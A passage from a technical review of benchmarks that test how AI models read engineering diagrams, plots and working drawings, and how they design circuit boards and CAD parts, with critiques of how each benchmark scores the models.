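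Even the unadjusted marks are not fully separate. The judge compares each stage with the reference solution and is instructed to deduct 7 marks from the algebra stage for a wrong key value or a wrongly applied boundary condition (a requirement at the edge of the system, such as a fixed temperature). A misread figure can therefore lower the algebra mark twice, first directly and then through the adjustment.

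EngJudge averages the eight adjusted marks to get an overall score, then subtracts 2 for each missing stage. It then cuts the score by up to half for incomplete answers, up to half for wordiness, and 10% for a physically impossible result.

### Scores by stage and subject

The results cover only two models, both from 2025. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.87 out of 10 overall and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.67. The table gives the average marks for each stage before and after adjusting for earlier errors.

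| Stage | Gemini, before | Gemini, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem characterisation | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.13 | 7.13 |
| Assumptions | 7.93 | 6.01 | 5.85 | 4.42 |
| Visual interpretation | 8.72 | 5.81 | 7.49 | 4.47 |
| Equation selection | 8.14 | 5.48 | 4.40 | 2.85 |
| Logical reasoning | 7.48 | 4.71 | 4.11 | 2.17 |
| Algebraic accuracy | 4.34 | 2.74 | 2.30 | 1.38 |
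| Physical interpretation | 7.51 | 4.53 | 4.96 | 2.47 |
| Final answer | 5.74 | 2.91 | 3.41 | 1.47 |

Both models lose the most marks on algebra, with or without the adjustment. Wasiq and colleagues also list diagram interpretation among the main weaknesses, although it is both models' best stage before the adjustment. Misreading diagrams may matter more in some topics. In a pilot study with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, it caused 55% of the errors in bending problems and 57% in problems on thermal resistance networks.

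Ranking the two models by final answer would not change their order, but a larger comparison suggests that the choice of measure can matter when models have similar scores. In *PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad-level physics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 on final answers (18.5% to 17.9%) but lower on the solution process (33.6% to 36.8%). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 took the top two places on both measures.

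Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.33 in thermodynamics, 3.25 in mechanics of materials, 2.85 in dynamics, 2.34 in fluid mechanics and 2.01 in heat and mass transfer. The order changed when the same judge gave all eight marks in a single pass without the detailed rules, with mechanics of materials scoring lowest.

Four published failures show how varied the causes are:

- In a thermodynamics problem, the model overlooked stops drawn inside a cylinder. It therefore kept the pressure constant throughout the compression, although the volume becomes constant once the piston reaches the stops.
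- In a fluids problem, it read the set-up adequately but calculated an excess pressure of about 364 kPa where a jet leaves a nozzle into open air. The excess pressure there is zero.
- In a cooling problem, it looked up the properties of air at the temperature of the incoming stream. The convention for that formula is to use the average of the stream and surface temperatures, about 10 degrees higher.
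- In a dynamics problem, it left out part of a satellite's rotation and underestimated the angular momentum by about 45%.

### What a score of 2.87 means

Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 2.87 under EngJudge is not a success rate. The same judge gave the same solutions 8.00 when it marked them in a single pass. Wasiq and colleagues attribute the difference to leniency in single-pass marking, but much of it comes from EngJudge's design. Before any adjustment, the eight stages average 7.19. Adjusting for earlier errors lowers this to 5.03, and missing stages lower it to 4.75. Deductions for incompleteness, wordiness and impossible results then remove about 40% of what is left.

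The final-answer marks give a rough estimate of how often the model was right. If correct answers get 10 and wrong ones get between 0 and 3, an average of 5.74 means that between 39% and 57% of answers were correct. Answers with several parts make this estimate less precise, but it is more useful to a prospective user than the overall score.

The scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.95 under EngJudge and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.42. The order of the two models stayed the same, so bias towards a model from the judge's own family does not explain the ranking.

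Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between the judge's marks and human marks, with a mean error of 0.67 on the ten-point scale, but they derived the human marks from the judge's. Nine students each reviewed four solutions, saw the judge's marks, and chose one of five responses from "much too low" to "much too high". The researchers then calculated each human mark by moving the judge's mark up or down by at most 2 points.

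This method almost guarantees a high correlation. If the judge's marks were spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the students picked responses at random, the correlation would still be about 0.92. The students considered 49% of the marks about right, which is more informative. They had also judged each stage correct or incorrect before seeing its mark, but those judgments were not used in the published correlation.

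### The same problems in words

Unlike EngVQA, *SoM-1K* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a text control, in which models work from written descriptions of the figures. It covers 1,065 problems in mechanics of materials, 630 of them on beams. Experts corrected each description, which gave the supports, dimensions and loads but no hints about the solution. They also marked the answers, accepting a solution only if both the reasoning and the result were correct. The best of the eight models, the text-only Qwen-plus, solved 56.6% of the problems from the descriptions.

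For 100 problems that no model solved, the experts identified the first mistake in each solution. With the figure alone, the first mistake was in extracting information in 34% of Qwen-VL's solutions, 19% of Doubao's and 10% of GPT-4o's. With the description instead of the figure, these shares fell to 6%, 3% and 2%. The models still failed all 100 problems, most often because they misapplied the mechanics, a weakness that misreading the figure had hidden in some solutions.

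Culleton and Chang found a larger effect of drawings on easier problems. ChatGPT-5 solved all 25 of their problems as text, 17 when the researchers redrew them as diagrams, and 15 when they also changed the numbers. The perfect score on text partly reflects selection, since ChatGPT had written the problems and the researchers were looking for ones it could reliably solve.

They attribute the drop more to multi-step reasoning than to image recognition. But ChatGPT-5 solved all ten multi-step problems when they were presented in words and only four when they were presented as drawings, so the length of the solution cannot be the whole cause. It may have misread the drawings, or read them correctly and lost track of a value later. Scoring a transcription of each drawing would have shown which happened.

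### Physics questions that need their figures

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, May 2026), a study from University College London, reports more favourable results. The researchers wrote 15 questions that can be answered only by using the diagram, with five each on classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. The quantum mechanics questions all use Feynman diagrams. Four models answered every question three times in November and December 2025, and people marked all the solutions using a scheme that allowed partial credit. The scores below are percentages of the available marks.

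| Model | Mechanics | Electromagnetism | Feynman diagrams | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 95.8 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5 | 94.6 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 83.3 |

The hardest electromagnetism question was a circuit with several loops. Gemini 3.0 Pro got full marks, while ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash applied Kirchhoff's laws correctly but made small mistakes about how the circuit was connected. The Feynman diagram questions asked for missing particles and whether a process is allowed, much less than the full amplitude that FeynmanBench requires.

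In one mechanics question, a horizontal force holds a 25 kg box on a 40° slope with a friction coefficient of 0.2, and the models must find the range of forces that keep the box still. The correct range is about 134 to 306 N. In some attempts, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the force to be parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook problems. This gives about 120 to 195 N, because it leaves out the way a horizontal push presses the box against the slope and increases the friction. The two newer models usually read the direction correctly.

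Donaldson and colleagues observe that the newer models describe the figure in structured text before calculating, and suggest that this grounds the later steps. The study did not test the models without such a description, so the habit may not be the cause of their better reading. The EngVQA results also give reason for caution. Both models were required to describe the figure first, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned its best mark for that description but still lost more than half the marks for algebra.

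The sample is very small. Each subject score rests on five questions, because repeated attempts at the same question are not independent tests. Even a model that answered all 15 questions correctly could fail up to about 18% of similar questions, at the 95% confidence level. Another physics-teaching study, *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026), found a larger gap. Its three models solved about 96% of text problems, but accuracy fell by as much as 30% on problems with figures. Structured prompts corrected all the visual errors, which suggests the models could extract the information when directed to it.

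Both main studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models cannot fully explain why the London results look so much better than EngVQA's. The marking accounts for a large part of the difference. The model's London score of 88.8% is close to the 8.00 out of 10 that its EngVQA solutions received in a single pass. The problems also differ, as many in EngVQA involve long calculations with tables of material properties.

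### Calculation and judgement in current models

Algebra is probably a much smaller obstacle for current models. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (October 2026), Yang and Wang gave 12 models text-only problems about steel beams and spinning disks. When asked for the load at which a beam collapses or the speed at which a disk bursts, the models typically came within 0.014% of the correct value. Seven of the 12 solved at least 19 of 20 ordinary beam problems.

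The same models differed widely when the stated load was greater than the beam could carry. The bending moment left after unloading, one of the requested quantities, then has no valid value, and the model should report that it cannot solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did so for all 20 overloaded beams, Gemini 3.8 Flash for two, Claude Opus 5 for one and Claude Opus 4.8 for none.

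In one reply about a beam loaded 30% beyond collapse, Opus 5 stated that the load exceeded the limit but still gave a value for the remaining moment and labelled the problem "solved". Under EngJudge's headings, the physical interpretation would be right and the final answer wrong. The response format may have contributed to the error, because one label covered four quantities, three of which still had valid values.

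Yang and Wang then asked about new designs in two ways, either requesting a full solution or asking only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. When asked only about feasibility, Opus 5 correctly rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 impossible beams it was given. Neither rejected a valid design. The same models had accepted some of these impossible designs when asked for a full solution, so an engineer can benefit from asking about feasibility in a separate question before requesting the numbers.

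## Reading values from plots and working drawings

Beam and circuit diagrams usually show each value beside the part it describes. On a plot, the reader has to estimate values that fall between tick marks, so even a careful reading is slightly off. Working drawings do print their values, but one sheet may hold hundreds, and the reader has to work out which number belongs to which edge, steel bar or room.

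### Fifteen families of plots

*PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tested how well models read engineering plots, using 450 plots in 15 families of 30. The families include step responses (how a system reacts to a sudden change in its input), Bode plots (how a circuit treats different frequencies), stress-strain curves for materials and pump performance curves. A program drew every plot from known parameters, so the correct values are exact. About 30% of the plots have weakened visual aids, such as fewer tick marks or tighter axes, but a person can still read them.

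Four models took the test in January 2026. They had to return only numbers in a fixed format. A number passes if it falls within a tolerance meant to match how precisely a person could read that quantity. Many plots also have checkpoints, which are intermediate readings such as the height of a peak. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Final values within tolerance | Checkpoints within tolerance | Plots with every final value right |
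|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 76.9 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 68.3 | 32.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. Newer models have replaced all four and would probably do better, as they do on Chartography's specialised charts.

Ravishankara uses the checkpoints to locate errors. A model that passes the checkpoints but gets the final values wrong needs better calculation, and one that fails the checkpoints is misreading the plot. This diagnosis works for a single plot but less well for the averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 score higher on the final values than on the readings that are meant to lead to them. One likely reason is that only some plots have checkpoints, so the two averages cover different mixes of questions.

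All four models found every resistance from a plot of current against voltage, and they got 72% to 90% of the values right on Bode magnitude plots. Their lowest scores were 7% to 23% on band-pass filters, which let through a limited range of frequencies, and 25% to 50% on frequency spectra.

Ravishankara attributes the weak families mainly to derived quantities, where small errors in several readings combine. The evidence for this is mixed. A resistance is also a derived quantity, a voltage divided by a current, and the models never missed one. The spectrum questions, by contrast, mostly ask for the frequencies of the two strongest peaks, which need no calculation.

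The band-pass questions ask for the peak frequency and the bandwidth. No model got both right on any plot. If these are the only two final values, the best model's pass rate of 23% means that it read the peak frequency correctly on at most 46% of the plots. It therefore often failed at a single reading, before any errors could combine. Bode plots also have a logarithmic frequency axis and caused much less trouble, so the axis may not be the cause.

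### How a reading error grows or shrinks

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios instead of equal differences. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 Hz is therefore

√(100 · 1,000) ≈ 316 Hz

A point halfway between 100 and 1,000 Hz on a logarithmic axis represents about 316 Hz. A model that treats the axis as linear reads 550 Hz, which is 74% too high. Even with the right scale, misplacing a point by two hundredths of the distance between 100 and 1,000 Hz gives an error of about 5%, wherever on the axis the point lies.

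The calculation that follows can enlarge an error or reduce it. Engineers often use a step response to find the damping ratio ζ, which describes how quickly a system's oscillations die away. For a standard second-order system, it depends only on the overshoot M, the fraction by which the response exceeds its final value before settling:

ζ = −ln M / √(π² + (ln M)²)

Suppose a step response settles at 1.00 and peaks at 1.16, which gives an overshoot of 16% and a damping ratio of about 0.50. If a model reads the peak as 1.20, its reading is only 3% too high, but the overshoot becomes 20%, a quarter too large. The error shrinks when the model calculates the damping ratio from that overshoot, which gives 0.46, about 10% too low.

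Calculating a filter's bandwidth from a plot can magnify a reading error. Bandwidth is the distance between the two frequencies at which the filter's output has fallen 3 decibels below its peak, or to about half the power. If those frequencies are 900 and 1,110 Hz, the bandwidth is 210 Hz. Reading the lower one as 945 Hz, an error of 5%, gives 165 Hz, which is 21% too low. The error is magnified more for narrower filters.

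Some values read from plots also depend on a convention. Settling time, for example, is the time until the response stays within either 2% or 5% of its final value, depending on the engineer's definition. The 5% definition gives a time roughly a quarter shorter for the same curve. A user who asks the model for its readings and definition along with the result can easily check both against the plot.

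### Four skills on a working drawing

A person using a working drawing has to read printed text, recognise and count symbols, match different views of the same object, and calculate lengths that the drawing does not state. Current evidence suggests that some of these skills are much harder for models than others.

*AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, January 2026) tested ten models on counting doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets in 120 floor plans. It also included 192 questions about 21 architectural and engineering drawings. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) contains 20,778 questions in ten categories about 3,281 drawings of machine parts and assemblies, with about a tenth of the questions kept for testing. The table compares models from three developers, with scores in percent.

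| Skill | Source | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text and tables | MechVQA | 97.7 | 93.2 | 97.7 |
| Counting doors exactly | AECV-Bench | 39 | 28 | 16 |
| Counting windows exactly | AECV-Bench | 34 | 27 | 16 |
| Matching views | MechVQA | 58.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Geometric calculation | MechVQA | 73.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 |

Both tests include Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The other models are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in MechVQA, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in AECV-Bench.

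Differences of a few points in the MechVQA rows mean little. The scores for matching views move in steps of two points, which suggests that the task has only 50 questions. The scores may also be too high. Kou and colleagues took many reference answers from a majority vote of strong models and discarded questions on which the models did not agree. This removes ambiguous questions, but probably also some clear, difficult ones.

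### Printed text and drawn symbols

Models from late 2025 could read most of the text on a legible drawing. In AECV-Bench, the best models scored up to 95% on questions about labels, dates, scales and notes. The benchmark's floor-plan results show how much models depend on such text. Gemini 3 Pro counted the bedrooms correctly on 89% of the plans and the toilets on 82%. Both kinds of room are usually labeled, whereas doors and windows are usually marked only by an arc or a break in the wall.

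The counts were often close. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 15% on average for doors and 20% for windows, so on a plan with seven doors it would typically miss or add about one. That may be accurate enough for a rough estimate, but not for ordering doors and windows.

Some of the errors probably come from misapplying the counting rules, not from misreading the symbols. Kondratenko and colleagues told the models to count each leaf of a double door separately, to treat French doors and sliding openings as windows, and to count adjoining windows as one. A model that applied everyday definitions could recognise every opening on the plan and still get the door and window totals wrong. Testing the models with and without these rules would show how much the rules contribute to the errors.

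Counting was also the weakest skill on real construction drawings. *DrawingVQA* (Jung, Fu and Golparvar-Fard, 2026) contains 92 questions about 33 structural drawings that had been "issued for construction", the version builders work from. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 48.9% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest model in the full results, scored 77.2%, almost the same as the 78.2% scored by graduate students and engineers with up to two years' experience. Engineers with at least three years' experience scored 94.9%, although they had only about a minute per question.

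The gap was much larger for quantity take-off, the counting and measuring builders do before ordering materials. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 33.3% of these questions correctly, and the experienced engineers 96.6%. Judging from the percentages, there were only 12 such questions, and a small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, got seven right. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models, but they are consistent with the floor-plan results.

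None of these counting scores comes from GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so anyone using those models should test them on a plan with known counts.

A model can also answer from the usual design rather than from the drawing. In one DrawingVQA example, a small circle on a welding symbol means the weld runs all the way round the joint, which is standard for the anchor shown. When Jung and colleagues removed the circle, models still chose the answer with the all-round weld. This is a single example, but the error matters for checking drawings, because a check is meant to find departures from normal practice, and a model that assumes normal practice will miss them.

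### Numbered parts in service manuals

Exploded diagrams in repair manuals add a step because the number beside each part refers to a row in a separate table. In *Enginuity* (June 2026), Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues gave four models 494 diagrams from US military manuals and asked them to list every numbered part with its part number, description and quantity.

The models found between 61% and 87% of the item numbers, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B did best, at 86.5% each. GPT-5.2's score rose from 60.8% to 81.7% when the prompt included an instruction to work step by step. Without that instruction, it often stopped after 10 to 15 entries when the list had more than 30.

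The descriptions were much worse. Their best overlap with the manual's wording was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the models received the diagram without the table of descriptions, so they had to guess each part's official name from its shape. Even a correct guess such as "self-locking nut" lost marks against the manual's "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". The score is therefore poor evidence of how well models connect a diagram to a table.

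The score for item numbers has the opposite weakness, because it counts the numbers a model finds but does not penalise those it invents. Since the numbers on such diagrams usually run in sequence, a model that listed 1 to 40 without reading the diagram could score well.

In a second task, the models received the diagrams with their tables and answered 60 questions from a domain expert. LLM judges gave the models average scores between 2.6 and 3.2 out of 5, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. The models often found the right region of the diagram but missed quantities or misread part designations. These averages are rough, because the judges agreed only moderately with the expert on a sample of 15 answers.

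Wiring diagrams were the hardest type in the first task. Across all prompts, the models found an average of 62% of the entries for wiring diagrams, compared with 79% for ordinary parts diagrams. Wiring diagrams generally lack simple item numbers, so the models had to rely on wire and connector labels. Only 26 of the diagrams were of this type.

When a quantity was illegible, the models tended to enter 1 instead of leaving the field empty. This is a particular risk for someone ordering parts from such a list, because the list looks complete and nothing in it distinguishes the quantities a model read from those it made up.

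### Matching views

Drawings of machine parts usually show the same object from several directions. A rectangle in the front view may be a block or an upright cylinder. The view from above shows a rectangle for the block and a circle for the cylinder. For a more complex part, the reader has to follow each edge and hole from one view to the next.

Drawings follow different conventions for arranging the views. In third-angle projection, usual in the United States, the view from the left is placed to the left of the front view, while in first-angle projection, usual in Europe, it is placed to the right. A reader who assumes the wrong system can end up with a mirror image of the part, even with every dimension correct.

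General models from 2025 did poorly at reading working drawings. On MechVQA's questions about projection and multiple views, the best general model, the open GLM-4.6V, scored 62%. Scores varied more on questions about how the parts of an assembly fit together, from 0% for the small open model Llama-3.2-11B to 74% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus, with Gemini 3 Pro at 46%.

Kou and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion parameters, on questions from their collection. This raised its overall score from 60.2% to 84.9%, higher than any general model they tested. Its score rose from 22% to 84% on assemblies and from 20% to 64% on matching views. The test drawings were new to the model, but the types of question were not, so the gain may be smaller on a company's own drawings. Matching views remained its weakest category, where it answered only one more question correctly than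 GLM-4.6V.

### Calculating from dimension chains

Designers often leave out lengths that follow from others, so the reader has to calculate them. Consider a stepped shaft with three sections and an overall length of 120 mm, on which the drawing also gives lengths of 35 mm and 50 mm. If these form a chain, where each dimension line starts at the end of the previous one, the last section measures

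120 − 35 − 50 = 35 mm

If both dimension lines start at the left end of the shaft, the middle section is 15 mm long and the last one is 70 mm. The printed numbers are the same in either reading, and only the ends of the dimension lines show which is correct. A model can therefore copy and subtract the numbers correctly and still be wrong by a factor of two.

The arrangement of dimensions on a drawing determines how manufacturing errors add up. If a drawing gives three lengths in a chain, each accurate to ±0.1 mm, the total may vary by ±0.3 mm. A single dimension from end to end could limit the total variation to ±0.1 mm.

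The leading general models solved about three-quarters of MechVQA's geometric calculations, and GLM-4.6V solved 82.9%. These scores don't separate arithmetic mistakes from mistakes in choosing dimensions from the drawing. The arithmetic is usually short, so choosing the wrong dimensions probably causes more of the errors, but confirming this would require a control test that gives the dimensions in text.

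*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models can match a printed value to the right object, such as the two ends of a dimension line, the reference level of a height, or the set of items that a count covers. It has 1,800 questions about single sheets and 383 about several sheets, using drawings from real infrastructure projects. Each wrong option contains a specific matching mistake. A question has six options, of which one to four are correct, and a model must select exactly the right set, so a random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of success.

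The best of the seven models scored over 93%, the strongest evidence that a leading model can now match the values on a clean drawing to the right objects. Open models reached only 64%, so the choice of model matters a lot. A high reading score was also a poor guide to drafting ability, since the best score for producing a new sheet was 48%.

### Large sheets with scattered information

Results from the month before were far less favourable. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 377 questions about 107 complete drawing sheets from mechanical engineering, architecture and transport. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 52.7%, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna at 47.3% and Qwen3.8-Max at 46.8%.

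LED-BENCH's format explains part of the contrast with CivilCADBench. Models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and an answer with one missing or wrong element scored zero. The prompt also told them not to describe their reasoning. The sheets came from many sources and followed different drafting styles, whereas Zheng and colleagues plotted theirs directly from the designers' files. Uploading an unfamiliar sheet and asking an open question is closer to LED-BENCH's conditions.

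Li and colleagues sorted a sample of the errors into four stages:

| Stage of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Reading text, numbers or symbols | 12.1% |
| Assigning a correct reading to the wrong object | 17.2% |
| Reconstructing connections, order or correspondence between views | 47.3% |
| Combining the evidence into an answer | 23.4% |

By this count, simple misreading is the least important cause, but a second experiment suggests that limited visibility contributes more than the table implies. When four models received the whole sheet plus four fixed, overlapping crops of it, their average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 49.3%. The crops only gave a closer view of the same sheet, yet they removed about a fifth of all errors. Some errors counted as mistakes about connections must therefore have begun with details too small to follow.

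Sending the complete sheet with four overlapping enlargements is the simplest method that worked in all three fields. Earlier tests on circuits showed that cropping can lose connections, but in those tests the crop often replaced the full drawing. A more elaborate method, in which the model searched for relevant regions and then reread them, reached 49.7% but normally needed three requests instead of one. When the model chose at most two regions in advance, accuracy on mechanical drawings fell from 44.1% to 36.5%.

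Image size may also explain why some models did worse in certain fields. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.5% on mechanical drawings but 35.1% on architectural ones. The longer side of a typical mechanical image was about 1,450 pixels, compared with 6,800 for architecture, so a model that shrinks its input loses much more detail on the architectural sheets. However, Qwen3.8-Max scored between 46% and 48% in every field.

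DrawingVQA found a smaller effect of resolution. Average accuracy over eight models rose from 50.8% with full sheets about 1,100 pixels wide to 55.7% at about 4,500 pixels, then levelled off. Some questions came with ready-made crops whose resolution stayed the same, which would dilute the effect.

Sending a drawing as the original PDF instead of an image does not reliably improve accuracy, even though the PDF stores text and lines exactly. In DrawingVQA, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 each scored 5.4 points higher with the PDF, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.4 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.2 points lower. Models sometimes had a grid line and its label as machine-readable data but failed to connect the two, so they could not count the columns along the line.

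### Checking a drawing against a rulebook

Engineers often read a drawing to check whether a design meets a written requirement, so they must also find the right rule. *DesignQA*, by Doris, Grandi and colleagues, tests this with about 1,450 questions based on the 140-page rulebook of the Formula SAE student racing competition and on design data from a university team.

In the questions on dimensions, a model decides from an engineering drawing whether a design complies with a rule. A small reading error can reverse the decision. Suppose a rule requires a clearance of at least 50 mm and the drawing gives two heights above the ground, 980 mm and 925 mm. The clearance is the difference, 55 mm, so the design passes. A model that misreads 925 as 935, an error of about 1%, gets 45 mm and rejects the design.

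GPT-4o answered 83% of the dimension questions correctly when it received the whole rulebook with every question, but only 68% when a text search supplied short extracts. Guessing would give 50%, since the questions are yes or no. The search worked on plain text and lost the page layout, including headings, tables and illustrations.

In a follow-up, *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the search by comparing the question with images of the rulebook's pages. With this search, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the dimension questions rose from 63% to 77%. It rose to 82% when the model reasoned for longer and also received a description of the drawing that another model call had written from the full image and four enlarged quarters. That is nearly the score GPT-4o achieved when given the entire rulebook.

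In the remaining errors, the model often failed to find the component in the drawing that the rule referred to, and so compared the rule with the wrong measurement. Most of the original DesignQA models also had more difficulty with drawings that had a scale bar instead of printed dimensions, and with questions that required adding or subtracting several dimensions.

When Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues cut the drawing up along the outlines of its objects, the longer-reasoning version's accuracy on the dimension questions fell from 80% to 43%. The cuts separated parts from their labels or removed them altogether. The overlapping rectangles in LED-BENCH avoid most of this damage because they keep neighbouring lines and text together.

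Finding one rule by its number is now easy. GPT-5-mini reproduced the text of a named rule with an F1 score of 0.95 when the system combined page images with a keyword search. Finding every rule on a subject, such as the suspension, is much harder, and the best score was 0.56. Part of the shortfall comes from strict marking, since a model lost credit if it listed three sub-rules where the reference gave only the rule above them. But models also missed relevant rules, so a design can pass every check a model performs and still break a rule the model never found.

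## Producing parts, circuit boards and building plans

A request for a new circuit board or house plan has many acceptable answers, while a question about an existing drawing usually has only one. A model with the right tools can also test a draft before delivering it, such as by running a simulation or looking at a picture of the part it has modelled. Models released in late 2026 have designed working hardware under these conditions.

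### Three working devices

The strongest result comes from Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026), published on 9 November, the day the company released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic asked the model to design a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. All three prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuits.

The short request for the speakerphone described a puck that connects to a computer over USB-C, with microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna formed from the circuit board's copper (Rhodes, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field*). Fable 5.2 wrote the specification, drew the schematic, placed the components and routed the copper tracks. It also designed a case for 3D printing, wrote the firmware (the software stored in the device) and listed the parts to buy.

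Human engineers assembled the prototypes and ran the firmware under the model's direction. Anthropic's partner was Diode Computers, a Brooklyn company that designs and manufactures circuit boards. Diode had earlier helped Anthropic train Claude on electronics, so this was not an independent test. The claim also covers only the circuits, so the firmware or the cases may have needed changes.

The speakerphone has worked for weeks, but Anthropic does not know how the devices will hold up over longer use or whether they would pass the certification that commercial products need. Three successes are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a model that got only 37% of such boards right would still get three out of three about 5% of the time.

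Fable 5.2 did less well on PCB Gym, a larger internal test of placement and routing. It scored 69%, up from 25% for its predecessor, Fable 5, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026).

### From datasheet to circuit board

Anthropic and Diode began a little over a year earlier with a much simpler task. The model had to read a chip's datasheet (the manufacturer's technical description) and work out which other parts the chip needs to run.

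Ur Rehman, writing for Diode, describes the company's process for that task. The model receives the machine-readable datasheet and a few good examples, then writes the circuit as code in Zener, Diode's own language for schematics. Software then turns the code into a project for the board-design program KiCad. In two weeks this process produced about 250 reusable circuits, each built around a particular component.

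Code specifies a circuit's connections exactly, so the model doesn't have to read them from a picture. Models failed most often at that step on dense schematics. Software can also check the netlist for unconnected pins and miswired supply lines.

Diode also simulates filters, power supplies and similar circuits in SPICE, the family of simulators that includes ngspice. The simulation returns quantities such as gain and bandwidth. If these don't meet the specification, the model changes the circuit and simulates it again. At the time of Ur Rehman's account, engineers still approved every design.

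The netlist determines which pins connect, but the layout must also set each part's position and route every track without touching another. Earlier Claude models were unreliable at this, sometimes turning connectors the wrong way or placing supporting parts too far from their chips. For example, a small capacitor supplies a chip with sudden bursts of current, and a long track between them makes it less effective. The netlist is the same wherever the capacitor sits, so checking only the connections would miss the bad placement.

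Fable 5.2 began with the tracks that leave the least room for compromise, which are those for fast signals, high currents and signals sensitive to noise. On the voice-assistant hub, it started with USB and Ethernet, working on one pair of tracks at a time. USB and Ethernet both send a signal as the voltage difference between two tracks, so the tracks in a pair should be almost the same length. At 480 million bits per second, a common USB speed, each bit lasts about 2.1 nanoseconds. Signals travel roughly 15 cm per nanosecond along an ordinary board, so a 15 mm difference in length delays one half of the signal by about 5% of a bit's duration.

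The model also revised its own layouts. On the hub, it redrew tracks that crossed. On the speakerphone, it moved some signals to other pins of a chip, which eased a crowded area and freed board space. Moving a signal normally means changing the schematic, the tracks and sometimes the firmware together. A conventional routing program could not have done this because it takes the schematic as fixed.

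### Boards designed outside Anthropic

A user with no stated link to Anthropic got a similar result within three weeks. Svensson (2026), in *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, asked the model for a synthesiser module with a display, a filter and reverb. After some back and forth, the model spent about half an hour producing the circuit, the software and images of the result. Svensson had spent several evenings on simpler boards in the past. He soldered the parts using the model's assembly guide, and the module worked. It cost about $200 in total.

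A ready-made processor module handles most of the functions in this design, so the circuit around it is fairly simple. There were also two problems that no circuit simulation would have caught. Svensson measured the delivered components, some of which had undocumented dimensions or other properties, and the board needed a small revision before manufacture. The knobs are so close together that Svensson called the ergonomics terrible.

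OpenAI similarly says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can turn a schematic into a fully routed board in KiCad. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) reports that the model scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, on EEBench, a test of hardware-engineering agents. Claude Opus 5 scored in the same range. The developers of atopile, a system for designing boards in code, run the test and have a commercial interest in the field.

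Posch's main reservation is about moving from a prototype to production. A hobbyist needs only one board that works on the bench, but a manufacturer needs a board that handles unusual conditions. Manufacturers also have several independent engineers validate the board before paying for a production run.

### Rebuilding machine parts

BenchCAD tests whether a model can build three-dimensional parts by writing code for a computer-aided design (CAD) program. Earlier AI tools typically turned a picture directly into a surface. Stevenson (2026) explains in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* that this inevitably gives the part wrong dimensions. Code lists the construction steps, such as drawing a rectangle, giving it a thickness and drilling a hole, with exact dimensions that a person can check or change.

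The core of the current version, BenchCAD 2.1, has 100 cases in six tasks. In some tasks, the model rebuilds parts and assemblies from engineering drawings or rendered views, so it must read a figure as well as produce a design. In others, it wires circuit boards.

The first three scores below come from Stevenson's *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (2026), and the last comes from AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026).

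| Model | Version of the test | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | Anthropic's Claude Code | 0.835 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | BenchCAD's standard | 0.754 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 | Anthropic's Claude Code | 0.444 |
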